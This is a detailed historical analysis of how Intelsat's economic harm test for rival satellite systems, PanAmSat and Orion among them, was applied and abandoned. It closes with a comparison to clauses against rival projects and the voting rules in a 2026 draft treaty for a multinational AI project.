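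PanAmSat's first partner was Peru. PanAmSat's founder, Reynold Anselmo, had made his name in Spanish-language television in the United States, and according to FlightGlobal he invested $85 million of his own money. Via Satellite's *SSPI Timeline* (2010) records that he bought the satellite for $48 million, 60 per cent of its original price, after another customer cancelled. He booked it on the first flight of Europe's new Ariane 4 rocket and insured it for only half its value. Because he was spending his own money, he did not have to persuade lenders, who would probably have wanted permission from more than one country.

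The plan submitted to Intelsat covered only five of the satellite's 24 transponders. These five would carry video, data and private lines between the United States and Peru. PanAmSat intended thirteen others for domestic services and six for traffic between North America and Europe, but it had no firm plans for them yet. The United States and Peru promised to keep their traffic off the public switched network. The United States also promised that no other Intelsat member would use the satellite before meeting its own obligations under Article XIV.

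The Board of Governors saw no reason to doubt that Intelsat would otherwise have carried the traffic, so it counted all of it as a loss. It put the loss at up to 0.9 per cent of Intelsat's revenue requirements from 1987 to 1992, about three times the share it had estimated for Arabsat. Intelsat would have to raise its charges to make up the loss, and would have less freedom in assigning some services to its own transponders. The Board thought that careful planning could deal with the technical limits. In February 1987 it advised that there would be no significant economic harm, and the Assembly considered the case at an extraordinary meeting in April.

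The estimate was low partly because the plan covered only five of the satellite's 24 transponders. If the others had each diverted as much traffic on average, the eleven that PanAmSat intended for international use would have cost Intelsat about 2 per cent of its revenue. All 24 would have cost it 4.3 per cent, less than the 5 per cent that Intelsat had suggested in its 1984 study as a rough limit for one system.

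The commission gave its final approval in September 1987. The satellite, PAS-1, launched from French Guiana on 15 June 1988 with a European weather satellite and an amateur radio satellite, according to ESA's *Ariane 4 launch carrying a triple payload in 1988* (2009).

### Approval one country at a time

Reports seem to conflict on where PanAmSat could operate at launch. A ten-year retrospective in Energy Daily says it had approval only for service between the United States and Peru. Via Satellite says it had landing rights in seven countries but no customers. Just after the launch, Tech Monitor listed landing rights in the United States, Britain, West Germany, Scandinavia, the Dominican Republic and Peru, and contracts with Chile, Argentina, Ecuador and Venezuela.

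These reports probably describe different permissions. Only the Peruvian route had passed Intelsat's procedure. Landing rights are a state's permission to deliver a satellite signal within its territory, as Keenan (1996) explains in *Alpha Lyracom Space Communications v. Comsat Corp*, his ruling on PanAmSat's later lawsuit. The foreign countries on Tech Monitor's list also total seven if Scandinavia counts as three.

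Intelsat required a new coordination for each country that wanted to use PAS-1. The Intelsat documents that Hadar cites show how the approvals accumulated.

| Intelsat meeting | Users of PAS-1 | Considered by |
|---|---|---|
| April 1987 | United States and Peru | Assembly |
| October 1988 | Dominican Republic and Costa Rica; Britain and the United States, on the six transponders for transatlantic traffic | Assembly |
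| July 1989 | Argentina | Assembly |
| December 1989 | Austria | Board |
| June 1990 | Nine Caribbean and Latin American states outside Intelsat | Board |
| September 1990 | Uruguay, Venezuela and British territories in the Caribbean | Board |

By then the Board had also made favourable findings for Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and several smaller countries. In October 1988 the Assembly extended the approval of the first five transponders to ten years.

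Intelsat learned little about economic harm from the repeated coordinations. The American Signatory pointed out in 1990 that the original forecasts had already assumed the transponders would be full. If five full transponders cost Intelsat 0.9 per cent of its revenue, the loss would be much the same whether Peru used all five or shared them with Costa Rica. New users still had to go through the procedure, although from October 1988 the Board could decide some of these cases without waiting for the Assembly.

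### Telephone monopolies as gatekeepers

In many countries a single ministry or state body both ran and regulated the telephone network. An international link needs an organization at each end, and PanAmSat could provide only the satellite between them. A telephone monopoly could refuse landing rights, or allow a service only through a joint venture or other arrangement with itself. Keenan notes that landing rights may have been "literally impossible to obtain" in some countries at some times.

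A monopoly had reasons to refuse PanAmSat apart from any wish to protect Intelsat. Suppose a bank pays the monopoly $5,000 a month for a private satellite line. The monopoly pays Intelsat $1,000 of that for the circuit and owns 5 per cent of Intelsat. If the bank installs its own dish and moves to PanAmSat, the monopoly loses the remaining $4,000, less any savings in running costs. Its share of Intelsat's lost $1,000 is only $50. On these invented figures, the monopoly would want to keep PanAmSat out even if it owned no part of Intelsat. It would be more willing to let PanAmSat in if the signal had to pass through its own earth station, because it could then keep charging the bank for much of the service.

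In April 1984 the Signatories unanimously resolved to urge one another "to refrain from entering into any arrangements" that might lead to competing systems, and they reaffirmed the resolution in 1985 and 1986. Comsat voted for the 1984 resolution but also presented a statement in favour of separate systems, on the State Department's instructions. Comsat's president, Irving Goldstein, told Congress that year that the resolution showed the frustration of America's treaty partners and was not a decision to boycott anyone.

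The resolution called on the telephone bodies to use a power they already had under national law. It was not a finding under Article XIV(d), which does not cover landing rights, and it came before any of the private applicants had reached the consultation stage. A favourable finding from Intelsat did not oblige any country to open its market.

Many governments shared the Signatories' view. The State Department received 51 letters of protest from 41 countries during the commission's proceedings. Hadar thinks European opposition softened after June 1987, when the European Commission proposed opening parts of the telecommunications market and separating regulators from operators. But in a November 1988 article that Hadar quotes, Dehble Shimman wrote that only West Germany and Britain had agreed to transmit to PanAmSat's satellite, both "rather grudgingly" and only for customers who specifically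 asked for PanAmSat instead of Eutelsat.

### How much delay came from Article XIV(d)

Article XIV(d) did not delay the launch. The Assembly considered the Peruvian route fourteen months before the launch, and the satellite then had to wait for the rocket's first flight. The Assembly met nineteen months after the commission's preliminary approval, but PanAmSat also had to find a partner and settle the technical details in that time, so the dates do not show how many of those months the Intelsat procedure took.

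After the launch, Intelsat's procedure probably caused some delay. These intervals run from Tech Monitor's June 1988 report to the Intelsat meeting that considered each country's use of the satellite.

| Country | Position in June 1988 | Intelsat meeting | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominican Republic | Landing rights | October 1988 | 4 months |
| Argentina | Contract | July 1989 | 13 months |
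| Venezuela | Contract | September 1990 | 27 months |

These intervals are upper limits on the delay that Intelsat caused. The Dominican case is the clearest, because the country had already given permission. A contract with Argentina or Venezuela does not prove that the country was ready to let PanAmSat operate, or that it had asked Intelsat for a finding. Since the Assembly had a six-month deadline, an interval of two years probably had other causes as well.

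The Intelsat procedure did not normally begin in a country whose telephone monopoly refused to deal with PanAmSat. France, Italy and Spain, for instance, are not among the PAS-1 users whose coordinations Hadar lists up to 1990. PanAmSat later accused the telephone bodies of all three countries of refusing it landing rights. If the accusation is right, reforming the economic harm test would not have helped PanAmSat in those countries.

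Delay was expensive for PanAmSat because its satellite, PAS-1, was ageing in orbit with empty transponders. The company planned for PAS-1 to work for twelve years, so each year without customers wasted about a twelfth of the investment. By 1991, however, the satellite was almost full, and in August 1995 PanAmSat launched PAS-4 and became the first private satellite company with global coverage, according to Via Satellite.

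### The antitrust suit against Comsat

On 25 July 1989, Anselmo and his company Alpha Lyracom, which traded as Pan American Satellite, sued Comsat in a federal court in New York. They said that it had conspired with other telecommunications bodies to keep PanAmSat out of the market. Newman (1991), in *Alpha Lyracom Space Communications, Inc. v. Communications Satellite Corporation*, summarizes the main allegations:

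- Comsat and other Signatories had passed a resolution to boycott private systems.
- They had delayed the consultations under Article XIV.
- They had set prices without regard to cost and bought more satellite capacity than Intelsat needed.
- Comsat had refused to do business with PanAmSat, and had told potential customers that PanAmSat would not complete its consultations in time.

A 1976 agreement between the United States and Intelsat gave "the representatives of the Parties and of the Signatories" immunity from lawsuits over their official acts. Comsat's protection therefore depended largely on whether it had acted on the government's instructions as the American Signatory or as a carrier selling Intelsat's circuits.

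PanAmSat argued that these words protected only the individuals who attended meetings, not Comsat itself. Judge Keenan disagreed and dismissed the suit in September 1990. On appeal, Newman thought PanAmSat's reading had some merit but upheld the immunity, because the 1971 treaty required the United States to protect Signatories as well as their representatives. He also reasoned that Congress could not have told Comsat to take part in Intelsat's decisions about competitors and then exposed it to antitrust suits for doing so.

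The immunity did not cover Comsat's conduct as a carrier, so the appeals court let PanAmSat rewrite its complaint. In the new version, PanAmSat cited the resolutions only as evidence that Comsat had conspired with fifteen telephone bodies in Latin America, the Caribbean and Europe. In 1994 Keenan refused to let PanAmSat add foreign telephone bodies as defendants, partly because the case was well advanced.

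In September 1996 Judge Keenan ruled for Comsat without a trial. He refused to consider the resolutions even as evidence of Comsat's motives, and he found that the remaining evidence would not let a reasonable jury infer a conspiracy. PanAmSat appealed only the exclusion of the resolutions. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld Keenan's ruling in May 1997 in *Alpha Lyracom Space Communications, Inc. v. Comsat Corporation*.

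The courts therefore never decided whether the 1984 resolution was a boycott. PanAmSat did have a fair chance to prove its case by other means, since the parties had questioned more than 35 current and former Comsat employees and exchanged over 330,000 pages of documents. By 1991, Intelsat had also approved the use of PanAmSat's satellite in at least ten of the fifteen countries. That is hard to reconcile with a complete boycott, and the telephone bodies more likely gave way slowly and on their own terms.

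Beyond this case, the immunity meant that competitors could not sue Comsat under American law for voting on their applications or joining resolutions against them.

### Orion and the other applicants

Orion had applied to the commission more than a year before PanAmSat, but the American and British Signatories did not ask Intelsat to coordinate Orion's system until 4 August 1988. Orion planned two satellites over the Atlantic, one starting in December 1991 and the other in April 1992. Their international public services would use the equivalent of 33 transponders of 36 megahertz each, on Intelsat's busiest route.

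In June 1989 the Board agreed that Orion would be technically compatible with Intelsat and would not prejudice direct links, but concluded that the system "will cause significant economic harm". Orion would divert traffic, change the Signatories' investment shares and leave Intelsat with less operating flexibility. Intelsat might also lose the use of some capacity on its own satellites.

The size of Orion's planned system helps explain why the Board treated it differently from PanAmSat. If each of Orion's 33 transponders had diverted as much traffic as each of PanAmSat's first five, Intelsat would have lost 5.9 per cent of its revenue, above the rough 5 per cent limit for one system. This estimate is only a guide, since the two systems' transponders served different routes and may have differed in size.

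The United States and Britain had promised to keep Orion off the public switched network and to limit its international use to the 33 transponders. They would also keep supporting Intelsat's efforts to buy enough satellites, keep its orbital positions and set charges that let it compete. The Board doubted that these measures would fully offset the harm. It did not recommend stopping Orion, but said it would develop business policies to keep Intelsat viable despite competition.

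The American and British governments both rejected the finding. The American government argued that Orion would increase total demand for satellite service and that the ban on public-network traffic already protected Intelsat. The British government called it "a nonsense" to judge harm by Intelsat's revenue without considering whether Intelsat could still carry out its global mission.

Orion's case took about eleven months from the request to the Assembly's meeting in July 1989, nearly twice the treaty's six months. Hadar describes the technical coordination as "lengthy and arduous", so questions about interference, rather than economic harm, probably caused much of the delay. General Dynamics, British Aerospace and the Japanese trading company Nissho Iwai were to own the system. Orion stayed in business until 1998, when Loral, another American satellite company, bought its assets, according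 to a later order by the FCC, the American regulator.

The commission gave provisional authority to four other applicants, RCA Americom, International Satellite, Cygnus and Financial Satellite. It later authorized two newer companies, Columbia and McCaw, which planned service across the Pacific. Hadar's examples of coordinations with Intelsat up to 1990 include none of these six, although he did not set out to list every case. Their absence does not show that the economic harm test stopped them, because they may have lacked money, customers or a foreign partner.

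### Whether the Assembly ever found significant harm

There is no record of the Assembly making an adverse economic finding against any system up to 1990, but the record is incomplete. The Board concluded that Orion would do significant harm, but this was only advice to the Assembly, and Hadar's account of the case ends with the Board's report. Elsewhere he writes that the American private systems "finally obtained a recommendation from INTELSAT", and he refers to Orion as already coordinated by Intelsat. The Assembly therefore probably let Orion proceed, perhaps because of the American and British promises, but it is unclear whether it accepted the Board's conclusion.

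The Assembly's 1983 vote against Orion was a political protest. Nobody had yet submitted the system for consultation, so the Assembly had no forecasts of traffic or revenue to judge.

Intelsat completed 388 consultations under Article XIV between 1980 and 1989, many of which did not involve the economic test. Hadar describes only some of them, and among these Orion is the only system that the Board expected to cause significant economic harm.

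## How and why the economic harm test was abandoned

In June 1989 Intelsat's Board of Governors concluded that Orion would cause significant economic harm. Intelsat then exempted larger and larger systems from the test, and in April 1997 the Assembly of Parties stopped considering economic harm in its reviews of separate systems. Article XIV(d) stayed in the treaty until members rewrote it for Intelsat's privatization.

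### Simpler procedures and higher thresholds

At first Intelsat made the test more thorough. In September 1985 the Board adopted a longer list of questions about each separate system. Hadar considers the new list stricter than the 1977 method, but the list still set no level at which harm became significant. In a 1990 review the Board said it had designed the questions to inform a judgement in each case and "not to produce a conclusive answer".

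The number of cases was also rising. In 1989 and 1990 Intelsat coordinated 129 networks under Article XIV, 71 of them international. The Assembly had begun to delegate decisions in October 1987, when it let the Board approve urgent use of a separate system for up to thirty days a year if Intelsat had no suitable capacity. The Director General could do the same after a disaster that threatened lives, if there was no time to ask the Board. Over the next two years the Assembly gave the Board more of the routine cases. The Board and the Director General could use these delegated powers to make favourable findings but not to refuse a case. If the Director General could not reach a favourable finding, the case went to the Board, and if the Board could not, it went to the Assembly.

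In 1990 the Assembly went further and set thresholds by size. If a system stayed off the public switched network and used no more than 30 transponders of 36 megahertz for international service, Intelsat would presume it harmless, although the Board could still order a full review. If a system connected to the public network, the Board could decide alone on up to 100 circuits. Anything larger needed a full review by the Board and the Assembly.

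According to Hadar, Intelsat based the thirty-transponder threshold on Orion. This was an odd model for a harmless system, since only a year earlier the Board had expected Orion's 33 transponders to do significant harm. The exemption applied to each system separately, so several systems could use it at once.

The thresholds soon rose. According to remarks by U.S. Federal Trade Commissioner Christine Varney in the OECD's *The Reform of International Satellite Organisations* (1996), Intelsat had dropped the economic test by mid-1994 for all systems not connected to the public network. It still examined connected systems with more than 1,250 circuits, and it planned to raise that threshold to 8,000 in 1995. Commerce Department official Jack Gleason told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Acting Associate Administrator Gleason on International Satellite Reform* (1997) that American companies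 had to show they would do no economic harm only if they wanted more than 8,000 circuits on a satellite, and that this requirement ended in April 1997.

| Date | Systems off the public network | Systems connected to it |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1990 | Economic review | Economic review |
| 1990 | Presumed harmless up to 30 transponders | Board decides alone up to 100 circuits; full review above that |
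| By mid-1994 | No economic review | Review only above 1,250 circuits |
| From about 1995 | No economic review | Review only above 8,000 circuits |
| From April 1997 | No economic review | No economic review |

The 8,000-circuit threshold was generous, because it let a single satellite carry the equivalent of about 12 per cent of American international circuits without an economic review. Pfeifenberger and Houthakker (1996), in *Does Intelsat Face Effective Competition in the Provision of its Services?*, counted about 4,000 voice and private-line circuits in use between the United States and all the countries that fibre-optic cables did not reach. These made up 6 per cent of American international circuits, which implies a total of about 67,000.

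The United States lifted its own restrictions on a similar timetable. It had banned private satellites from the public network partly to satisfy Article XIV(d). By November 1995 it had decided to end the ban in 1997, and Gleason reports that it did. As Varney pointed out, this was not enough, because a private satellite also needed permission to connect at the foreign end. PanAmSat had needed this kind of access in the 1980s, and a World Trade Organization agreement of February 1997 provided some of it. According to the FCC's *Amendment of the Commission's Regulatory Policies to Allow Non-U.S. Licensed Space Stations* (1997), 49 members undertook to open their satellite markets to foreign competitors, either in January 1998 or in stages.

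### Fibre-optic cables take the telephone traffic

Article XIV(d) had never applied to undersea cables, which mattered less when cables were small and expensive. According to Gleason, TAT-4, a transatlantic cable of 1965, added 138 voice paths at $365,000 each. TAT-8, the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable, added 37,800 paths in 1988 at $3,600 each. TAT-12/13 added 600,000 in the mid-1990s at about $1,000 each.

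In 1988 the United States also stopped requiring carriers to divide their traffic between cables and satellites. It wanted carriers to choose for themselves and Intelsat to adapt to competition. The change ended Intelsat's guaranteed share of American traffic just as a much cheaper alternative appeared.

Pfeifenberger and Houthakker found that on Atlantic and Pacific routes that had fibre, Intelsat's share of the American voice and private-line circuits in use fell from between 60 and 85 per cent in 1988 to about 25 per cent in 1993. Private satellites can have caused little of this decline, because the United States still barred them from ordinary telephone service, and telephony brought in only 3 or 4 per cent of PanAmSat's revenue from 1992 to 1994. Intelsat lost most of its share of these circuits while the economic harm test and the American ban still protected it from other satellites.

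Excluding traffic with Canada and Mexico, cables still carried three times as much switched voice traffic as satellites to and from the United States in 1996, and six times as much private-line traffic. *Communication Breakdown?* (Katkin, 2005) cites an FCC order for these figures.

Intelsat's revenue rose from $706 million in 1994 to $911 million in 1996 even though its market share was falling, because the market was growing so fast. Donald Wear (1995), Intelsat's general counsel, wrote in *INTELSAT: Evolving to Meet the Challenges of a New International Telecommunications Marketplace* that switched services had supplied 80 per cent of revenue in 1988 and 52 per cent in 1994. He expected the figure to fall to 37 per cent by the end of the decade. Long leases of whole transponders, which customers used for television and private networks among other things, were replacing switched services.

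The American compromise of 1984 let private satellites compete for business services and television but reserved telephone traffic for Intelsat. By the mid-1990s cables were undermining that compromise by taking telephone traffic from Intelsat, which depended increasingly on services in which it already competed with PanAmSat and others.

### Intelsat's prices and its new customers

Wear argued that the treaty prevented Intelsat from responding properly to its competitors. They could offer discounts to win a customer and charge whatever customers on a busy route would pay, while Intelsat had to charge everyone the same price for the same type of service. In 1992 Intelsat's price for a standard digital channel was slightly below the price on a new Atlantic cable and less than half the price on a Pacific one. Wear expected prices on the next cables to be well below Intelsat's by 1996.

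Varney describes a more aggressive Intelsat, which cut prices deeply for customers on busy routes who might otherwise leave. Both accounts could be true, since Intelsat could still design a cheaper type of service for large customers. But Varney relies on an article by two critics of Intelsat and does not say how large the cuts were.

Rate averaging could also spread the benefits of competition. Pfeifenberger and Houthakker point out that if cables force Intelsat to lower its rate on a busy route, customers on thin routes get the lower rate too. In the earlier example, Intelsat had 10,000 circuits, costs of $60 million and a rate of $6,000, and a competitor offered $5,500 on the busy crossing. If Intelsat matched that price for everyone, it would collect $55 million and lose $5 million. But if its traffic then grew by 9 per cent and the existing satellites could carry it, Intelsat would break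 even, and poor countries would be paying less than before the competitor arrived. Such growth is quite plausible in a fast-growing market, but in a stagnant one Intelsat's original fear would be justified.

Intelsat also loosened the Signatories' control over access to its satellites. The Board let each Signatory decide whether other companies in its country could deal with Intelsat directly. More than fifty customers ordered capacity this way in 1996, according to Gleason, and a few outsiders had become investors. The United States did not allow direct access because it preferred to increase competition by encouraging other satellite systems.

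These reforms made Intelsat harder to govern as a group of monopolies. Wear wrote that some Signatories now had to supply Intelsat capacity to their domestic competitors. Others had become private companies and wanted different things from their investment, so consensus took longer to reach.

### Service to poor countries

Intelsat and its defenders argued that competition would endanger service to poor countries. Wear wrote that only Intelsat was obliged to serve thin routes, and that its competitors did not invest there because they expected too little profit. If competitors took the busy routes, Intelsat would have less money to support the thin ones. In an April 1997 study that Gleason summarizes, the economist Leonard Waverman counted 73 countries that relied entirely on satellites for international links, all of them developing countries and most in Africa. He expected the number to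 fall to 50 or fewer by the turn of the century.

It was less clear that busy routes were subsidizing thin ones. Varney cites a claim that numerous studies, including one commissioned by Intelsat, had failed to find such a subsidy. She adds that averaged rates could make thin routes subsidize busy ones, if everyone helped pay for sophisticated equipment that only the busy routes used. But researchers at the Rand Corporation wrote in 1995 that little was known about subsidies between routes, so the studies may have missed a subsidy for lack of data. The researchers also thought competition on the profitable routes would make averaged rates hard to keep.

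Varney thought PanAmSat's history was evidence against the fear, because the company began with Latin America rather than the supposedly profitable North Atlantic. Gleason gives a good reason to discount this evidence. PanAmSat could not sell ordinary telephone service, so the busiest telephone routes were less attractive to it than they would have been to an unrestricted competitor.

Even if the subsidy existed, callers may have seen little of it. Intelsat sold to Signatories, and in all 73 countries the Signatory was a state-owned monopoly that could keep the savings. Waverman traced the yearly price of one telephone circuit in 1992:

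| Stage | Price per year |
|---|---|
| Intelsat's own cost | $1,000 |
| Intelsat's charge to the Signatory | $3,300 |
| Comsat's charge to American carriers | $12,000 |
| What American customers paid | $37,512 |

In the earlier example, losing nearly a third of its traffic to a competitor led Intelsat to raise its charge by about 40 per cent. An increase of 40 per cent here would have added $1,320 to the cost of the circuit, or 3.5 per cent of what American customers paid. Waverman did not give a similar breakdown for poor countries, but he found that many of the Signatories supposed to benefit from Intelsat's averaged rate charged the highest retail prices. Callers in those countries would probably have gained more from competition at home than from protecting Intelsat.

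Varney would have replaced any hidden subsidy with an open one, so that citizens could see who paid and who received it. Her argument is sound as economics, but open subsidies depend on governments' willingness to keep paying them, whereas an averaged rate did not need a new vote in a rich country's parliament every year.

### Privatization and the ORBIT Act

By 1995 Intelsat's members were considering a commercial subsidiary. In 1996 the United States proposed moving about half of Intelsat's assets into a new company with mostly outside owners, but a year later the members seemed likely to transfer no more than four to six satellites. In 1999 the Assembly decided to privatize the whole system. Katkin lists seven reasons the Board gave soon afterwards. They include inflexible prices, slow decisions that competitors could watch, and poor access to share capital, but not a lack of protection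 from competitors.

To make sure that Intelsat's privatization was real, the U.S. Congress passed the Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act, or ORBIT Act, in March 2000, although the State Department had warned that such a law could be counterproductive. As Katkin explains, the Act required Intelsat's successor to be an ordinary company under one country's law, without immunity from lawsuits. The former Signatories had to give up part of their ownership. If Intelsat missed the Act's deadlines, it would lose access to the American market for everything except a few core services such as public telephone calls. Complying would allow it to sell domestic service in the United States for the first time.

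The ORBIT Act also required technical coordination to follow the procedures of the International Telecommunication Union instead of Article XIV(d), and barred anyone from using coordination to obstruct competitors (OpenJurist, *47 USC 763a*). This requirement was one of the criteria for licensing Intelsat's successor in the United States. It targeted the technical part of the consultation, which was still in use, since the Assembly had dropped the economic part three years earlier. The Act therefore did not end the economic harm test, though it made a revival very unlikely.

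On 17 November 2000 the Assembly approved amendments to the treaty, which appear in *Overeenkomst inzake de Internationale Organisatie voor Telecommunicatie-satellieten* (Tractatenblad, the Dutch treaty series, 2002). They renumbered Article XIV as Article XI and deleted paragraphs (c) to (g), including the economic harm clause. In their place, members promised to act in a "transparent, non-discriminatory, and competitively neutral manner" so that the new company could meet its public obligations. The amended preamble dropped the aim of a single global system and gave increased competition as the reason for transferring the satellites to the company.

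The transfer took place in July 2001. A small treaty organization, ITSO, remained to supervise the company but owned no satellites. The company had to maintain worldwide coverage, give customers non-discriminatory access and serve "lifeline" customers, meaning those in countries that depended heavily on Intelsat. It signed contracts guaranteeing these customers capacity for a set number of years at prices no higher than before privatization. ITSO's Director General could help them settle disputes and could take the company to arbitration on terms set by the Assembly.

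These contracts protected poor countries directly, without restraining anyone who wanted to launch a competing satellite. Katkin found that by 2005 the company still served every country and territory, and he thought its commitments would survive a bankruptcy. He considered whether the eligibility rules were too strict for some lower-middle-income countries, and whether hidden subsidies had ended without a replacement, but he judged the overall danger to worldwide service remote. The price guarantee was modest, because cable prices were falling steeply and a promise not to exceed the old satellite price did not give lifeline customers a share in any later savings. ITSO's own money was meant to last only twelve years. After that, its funding would come through its agreement with the company it supervised, which might make it less independent.

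Private investors bought Intelsat for about $5 billion in 2005. The next year Intelsat bought PanAmSat, once its main private competitor. SES, the Luxembourg company that operates Astra, has owned Intelsat since July 2025. Astra was one of the systems Intelsat had examined for economic harm.

### Which explanations fit the dates

Two changes probably did the most to end the test. The 1984 American decision opened the market to private satellites, and fibre-optic cables then removed much of the reason to keep those satellites out of telephone service.

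Reagan's 1984 determination came three years before the simpler procedures and four years before the first transatlantic fibre cable. Katkin relates that in January 1985 all of Intelsat's 109 members except the United States supported a resolution against separate systems between America and Europe. The United States licensed them that summer anyway. It was Intelsat's largest single user, so its licences mattered more than the other members' votes. But the 1984 policy still protected Intelsat's telephone traffic, so it does not by itself explain why Intelsat gave up the test for that traffic too.

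Cables explain the later steps better. Intelsat set its first threshold for public-network circuits in 1990, two years after the TAT-8 cable opened, and raised it as cables took over the busiest telephone routes. Gleason says cables and separate satellites together made Intelsat reconsider its structure. He does not give the Assembly's reasons for dropping the test in 1997. The Assembly may simply have been following the United States, its largest member, which had already announced that its own ban would end that year. Even so, the Assembly had much less to protect than it had ten years earlier.

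The vague definition of harm and the test's lack of binding force help explain why it was abandoned so easily, but they cannot explain the timing, because both dated from 1973. The American and British governments rejected the Board's conclusion about Orion without apparent consequences, and within a year or so Intelsat was using Orion as its model of a harmless system. Making the test more precise did not preserve it either, because once Intelsat had a threshold in circuits, it could raise the number without arguing about what "significant" meant.

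A clear definition of significant harm might have ended the test sooner. The American regulator's 1985 definition compared Intelsat's return with the risk-free rate, and by that measure competition had not done Intelsat significant harm. In the mid-1990s Signatories usually earned at least 14 per cent on their capital, while Intelsat had borrowed at 6.75 per cent in 1993.

Members' own satellites had already produced lenient precedents from 1979 onwards, and they gave many states a reason to approve Europe's expansion in 1982. Yet the same states opposed the private American systems soon afterwards, so they seem to have wanted exceptions for themselves and a strict rule for others. European governments changed their position later, when they began to open their telephone markets. A 1994 European directive required them to remove obstacles to competing satellite services. Italy called for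 an end to the consultation procedure in its paper for the OECD meeting of November 1995.

The role of cheaper satellites is harder to assess. A new satellite still cost $200 million to $250 million in the mid-1990s, but it carried more traffic than its predecessors, and investors had become willing to pay for it. PanAmSat raised more than $600 million by selling debt. The market had also grown too large for economies of scale to justify a single owner. Varney cites a study of Intelsat's costs from 1967 to 1989 in which Neven, Röller and Waverman found that economies of scale ran out at a modest size. One ground station could control up to five satellites, and beyond about six satellites an owner could not reduce the share of capacity it held in reserve. Intelsat had 24 satellites in 1994. An earlier study by another economist had found larger economies, but Varney thought its methods were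 poor. The market grew gradually, so its growth cannot account for a change in any particular year, but it made competition much less wasteful than in the days of Early Bird.

The end of the Cold War came too late to have started the move away from the test. Reagan approved private competitors seven years before the Soviet Union dissolved, and Intelsat set its first thresholds one year before the dissolution. The end of the Cold War may have made the later steps easier, since the United States had supported Intelsat partly in response to Soviet success in space. By 1996 the American regulator had authorized at least five Russian satellites to carry traffic to and from the United States.

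## Monopoly clauses in proposals for a multinational AI project

A 2025 study by the research organization Forethought proposed Intelsat as a model for governing AI, drawing its lessons mainly from the years before Intelsat had serious competitors. Since then, the philosopher William MacAskill, who co-wrote the study, has drafted a treaty for an AI project with a clause against rival projects, and other writers have proposed stricter clauses. These clauses are meant mainly to make AI development safer, whereas Article XIV(d) protected Intelsat's revenue.

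### What Forethought takes from early Intelsat

Forethought treats Intelsat as proof that several governments can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic value. Intelsat achieved worldwide coverage in 1969, only eight years after President Kennedy's public commitment, and its members took two years to agree on an organization. Forethought credits this speed to American urgency, a small group of negotiators and interim terms that postponed the hardest questions. It also sees the weighted voting of 1964 as a plausible model.

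Forethought's paper counts Intelsat's near-monopoly of more than a decade among the successes, but it does not examine how much a clause against rivals contributed to it. The paper also says that the interim agreements disallowed regional systems, which is a stronger claim than the evidence of an oral understanding supports. Intelsat had other advantages that did not come from any clause, including Europe's lack of a suitable rocket and the American rule that guaranteed satellites a share of traffic. The paper leaves to future work both enforcement and the question of whether a multinational AI project is desirable.

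According to the study, the United States could have built the satellite system without foreign technology, but its AI companies depend on chips from TSMC in Taiwan, which in turn needs machines from ASML in the Netherlands. This difference matters for any monopoly clause because it gives American allies more bargaining power than they had in 1964. If they joined a project, its members could also deny a rival the chips it needed.

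### MacAskill's draft treaty

MacAskill published his plain-English treaty in January 2026 as an appendix to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls the organization "Intelsat for AGI" and expects many of the details to be wrong. It would have nine founding members:

- the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence;
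- the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of chips.

Other countries, including China, could join later. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely, although Taiwan could invest later as "Chinese Taipei". Companies worth more than $1 trillion could also buy shares. The project would hire one or more AI companies to develop AGI and keep half of its computing capacity in the United States.

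Under the clause against rivals, any member that wanted to train an AI model with more than 10²⁷ operations (individual arithmetic steps) would need the project's approval. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fiftieth of that threshold. The member would also have to accept oversight to verify that it was not giving the model the ability to "meaningfully automate AI R&D". MacAskill worries that AI systems able to do AI research could improve their successors very quickly.

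Countries outside the project would not have to obey the clause, but they would have strong reasons to. A country would be "in good standing" if it had verifiably not tried to train a model above the limit without permission, and had not launched cyberattacks or other aggression against members. It could then buy access to some of the project's models and trade in products developed with AI. Members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries in good standing would also share 10 per cent of the project's equity, half of it divided equally and half by population. If there were 100 such countries, one with 2 per cent of their combined population would receive 0.15 per cent of the equity. If the project made profits of $200 billion a year, that country's share would be $300 million a year.

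A country that lost its good standing would lose all of this and any AI-related trade with members. Even countries in good standing could not count on buying the most advanced chips, because the draft lists access to them among the extra benefits of membership.

MacAskill describes the restriction on members in three ways. In his summary, members agree to ban all frontier training runs outside the project, meaning runs at or near the largest scale yet reached. In his fuller description, they stop training frontier models for AI research and development. In the treaty text, they may train above the limit if the project approves. A ban would give the project a legal monopoly, but a licensing rule like the one in the treaty text would do so only if the project refused every application. Under that rule, a company might get permission to train a very large weather-prediction model, provided the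 model could not do AI research.

### Votes in the draft treaty

Votes would depend on equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent, the other eight founders together 15 per cent, and countries in good standing 10 per cent. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or whether an outsider is in good standing, would need a two-thirds majority.

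If all the equity carried votes, the founders would together hold 67 per cent, just over the two-thirds needed for a major decision. The United States would need 14.7 of its partners' 15 percentage points, so almost any one of them could block a decision unless other countries made up the difference. But companies' shares carry no votes, and unsold shares presumably don't either. MacAskill restricts the project's board to countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment, which would exclude most small countries, and it is unclear whether shares held by non-members would carry votes.

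| Equity that carries votes | Total | Two-thirds of total | Needed from others by the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 66.7 | 14.7 |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 90 | 60 | 8 |
| All except the 23% for later investors | 77 | 51.3 | None |
| Founders' shares only | 67 | 44.7 | None |

The United States could therefore make even major decisions alone when the project began, or later if companies bought all the shares on offer. In MacAskill's summary, major decisions also require the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, which would prevent this. With nine founders, the United States would need the support of five of its eight partners. The treaty text omits this condition, so the partners might have no formal check on the United States.

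The draft does not list approval of a member's training run among the major decisions. On a plain reading, the United States could license an American company over every other member's objection and refuse to license a Japanese one. Enforcement is a major decision, but the other shareholders hold at most 48 per cent, so they could never reach the two-thirds needed to act against the United States. American control is partly deliberate. In an introduction to its work on such projects, Forethought says it would give other countries influence over only a few decisions, because this would make the plan more acceptable to Washington and less bureaucratic.

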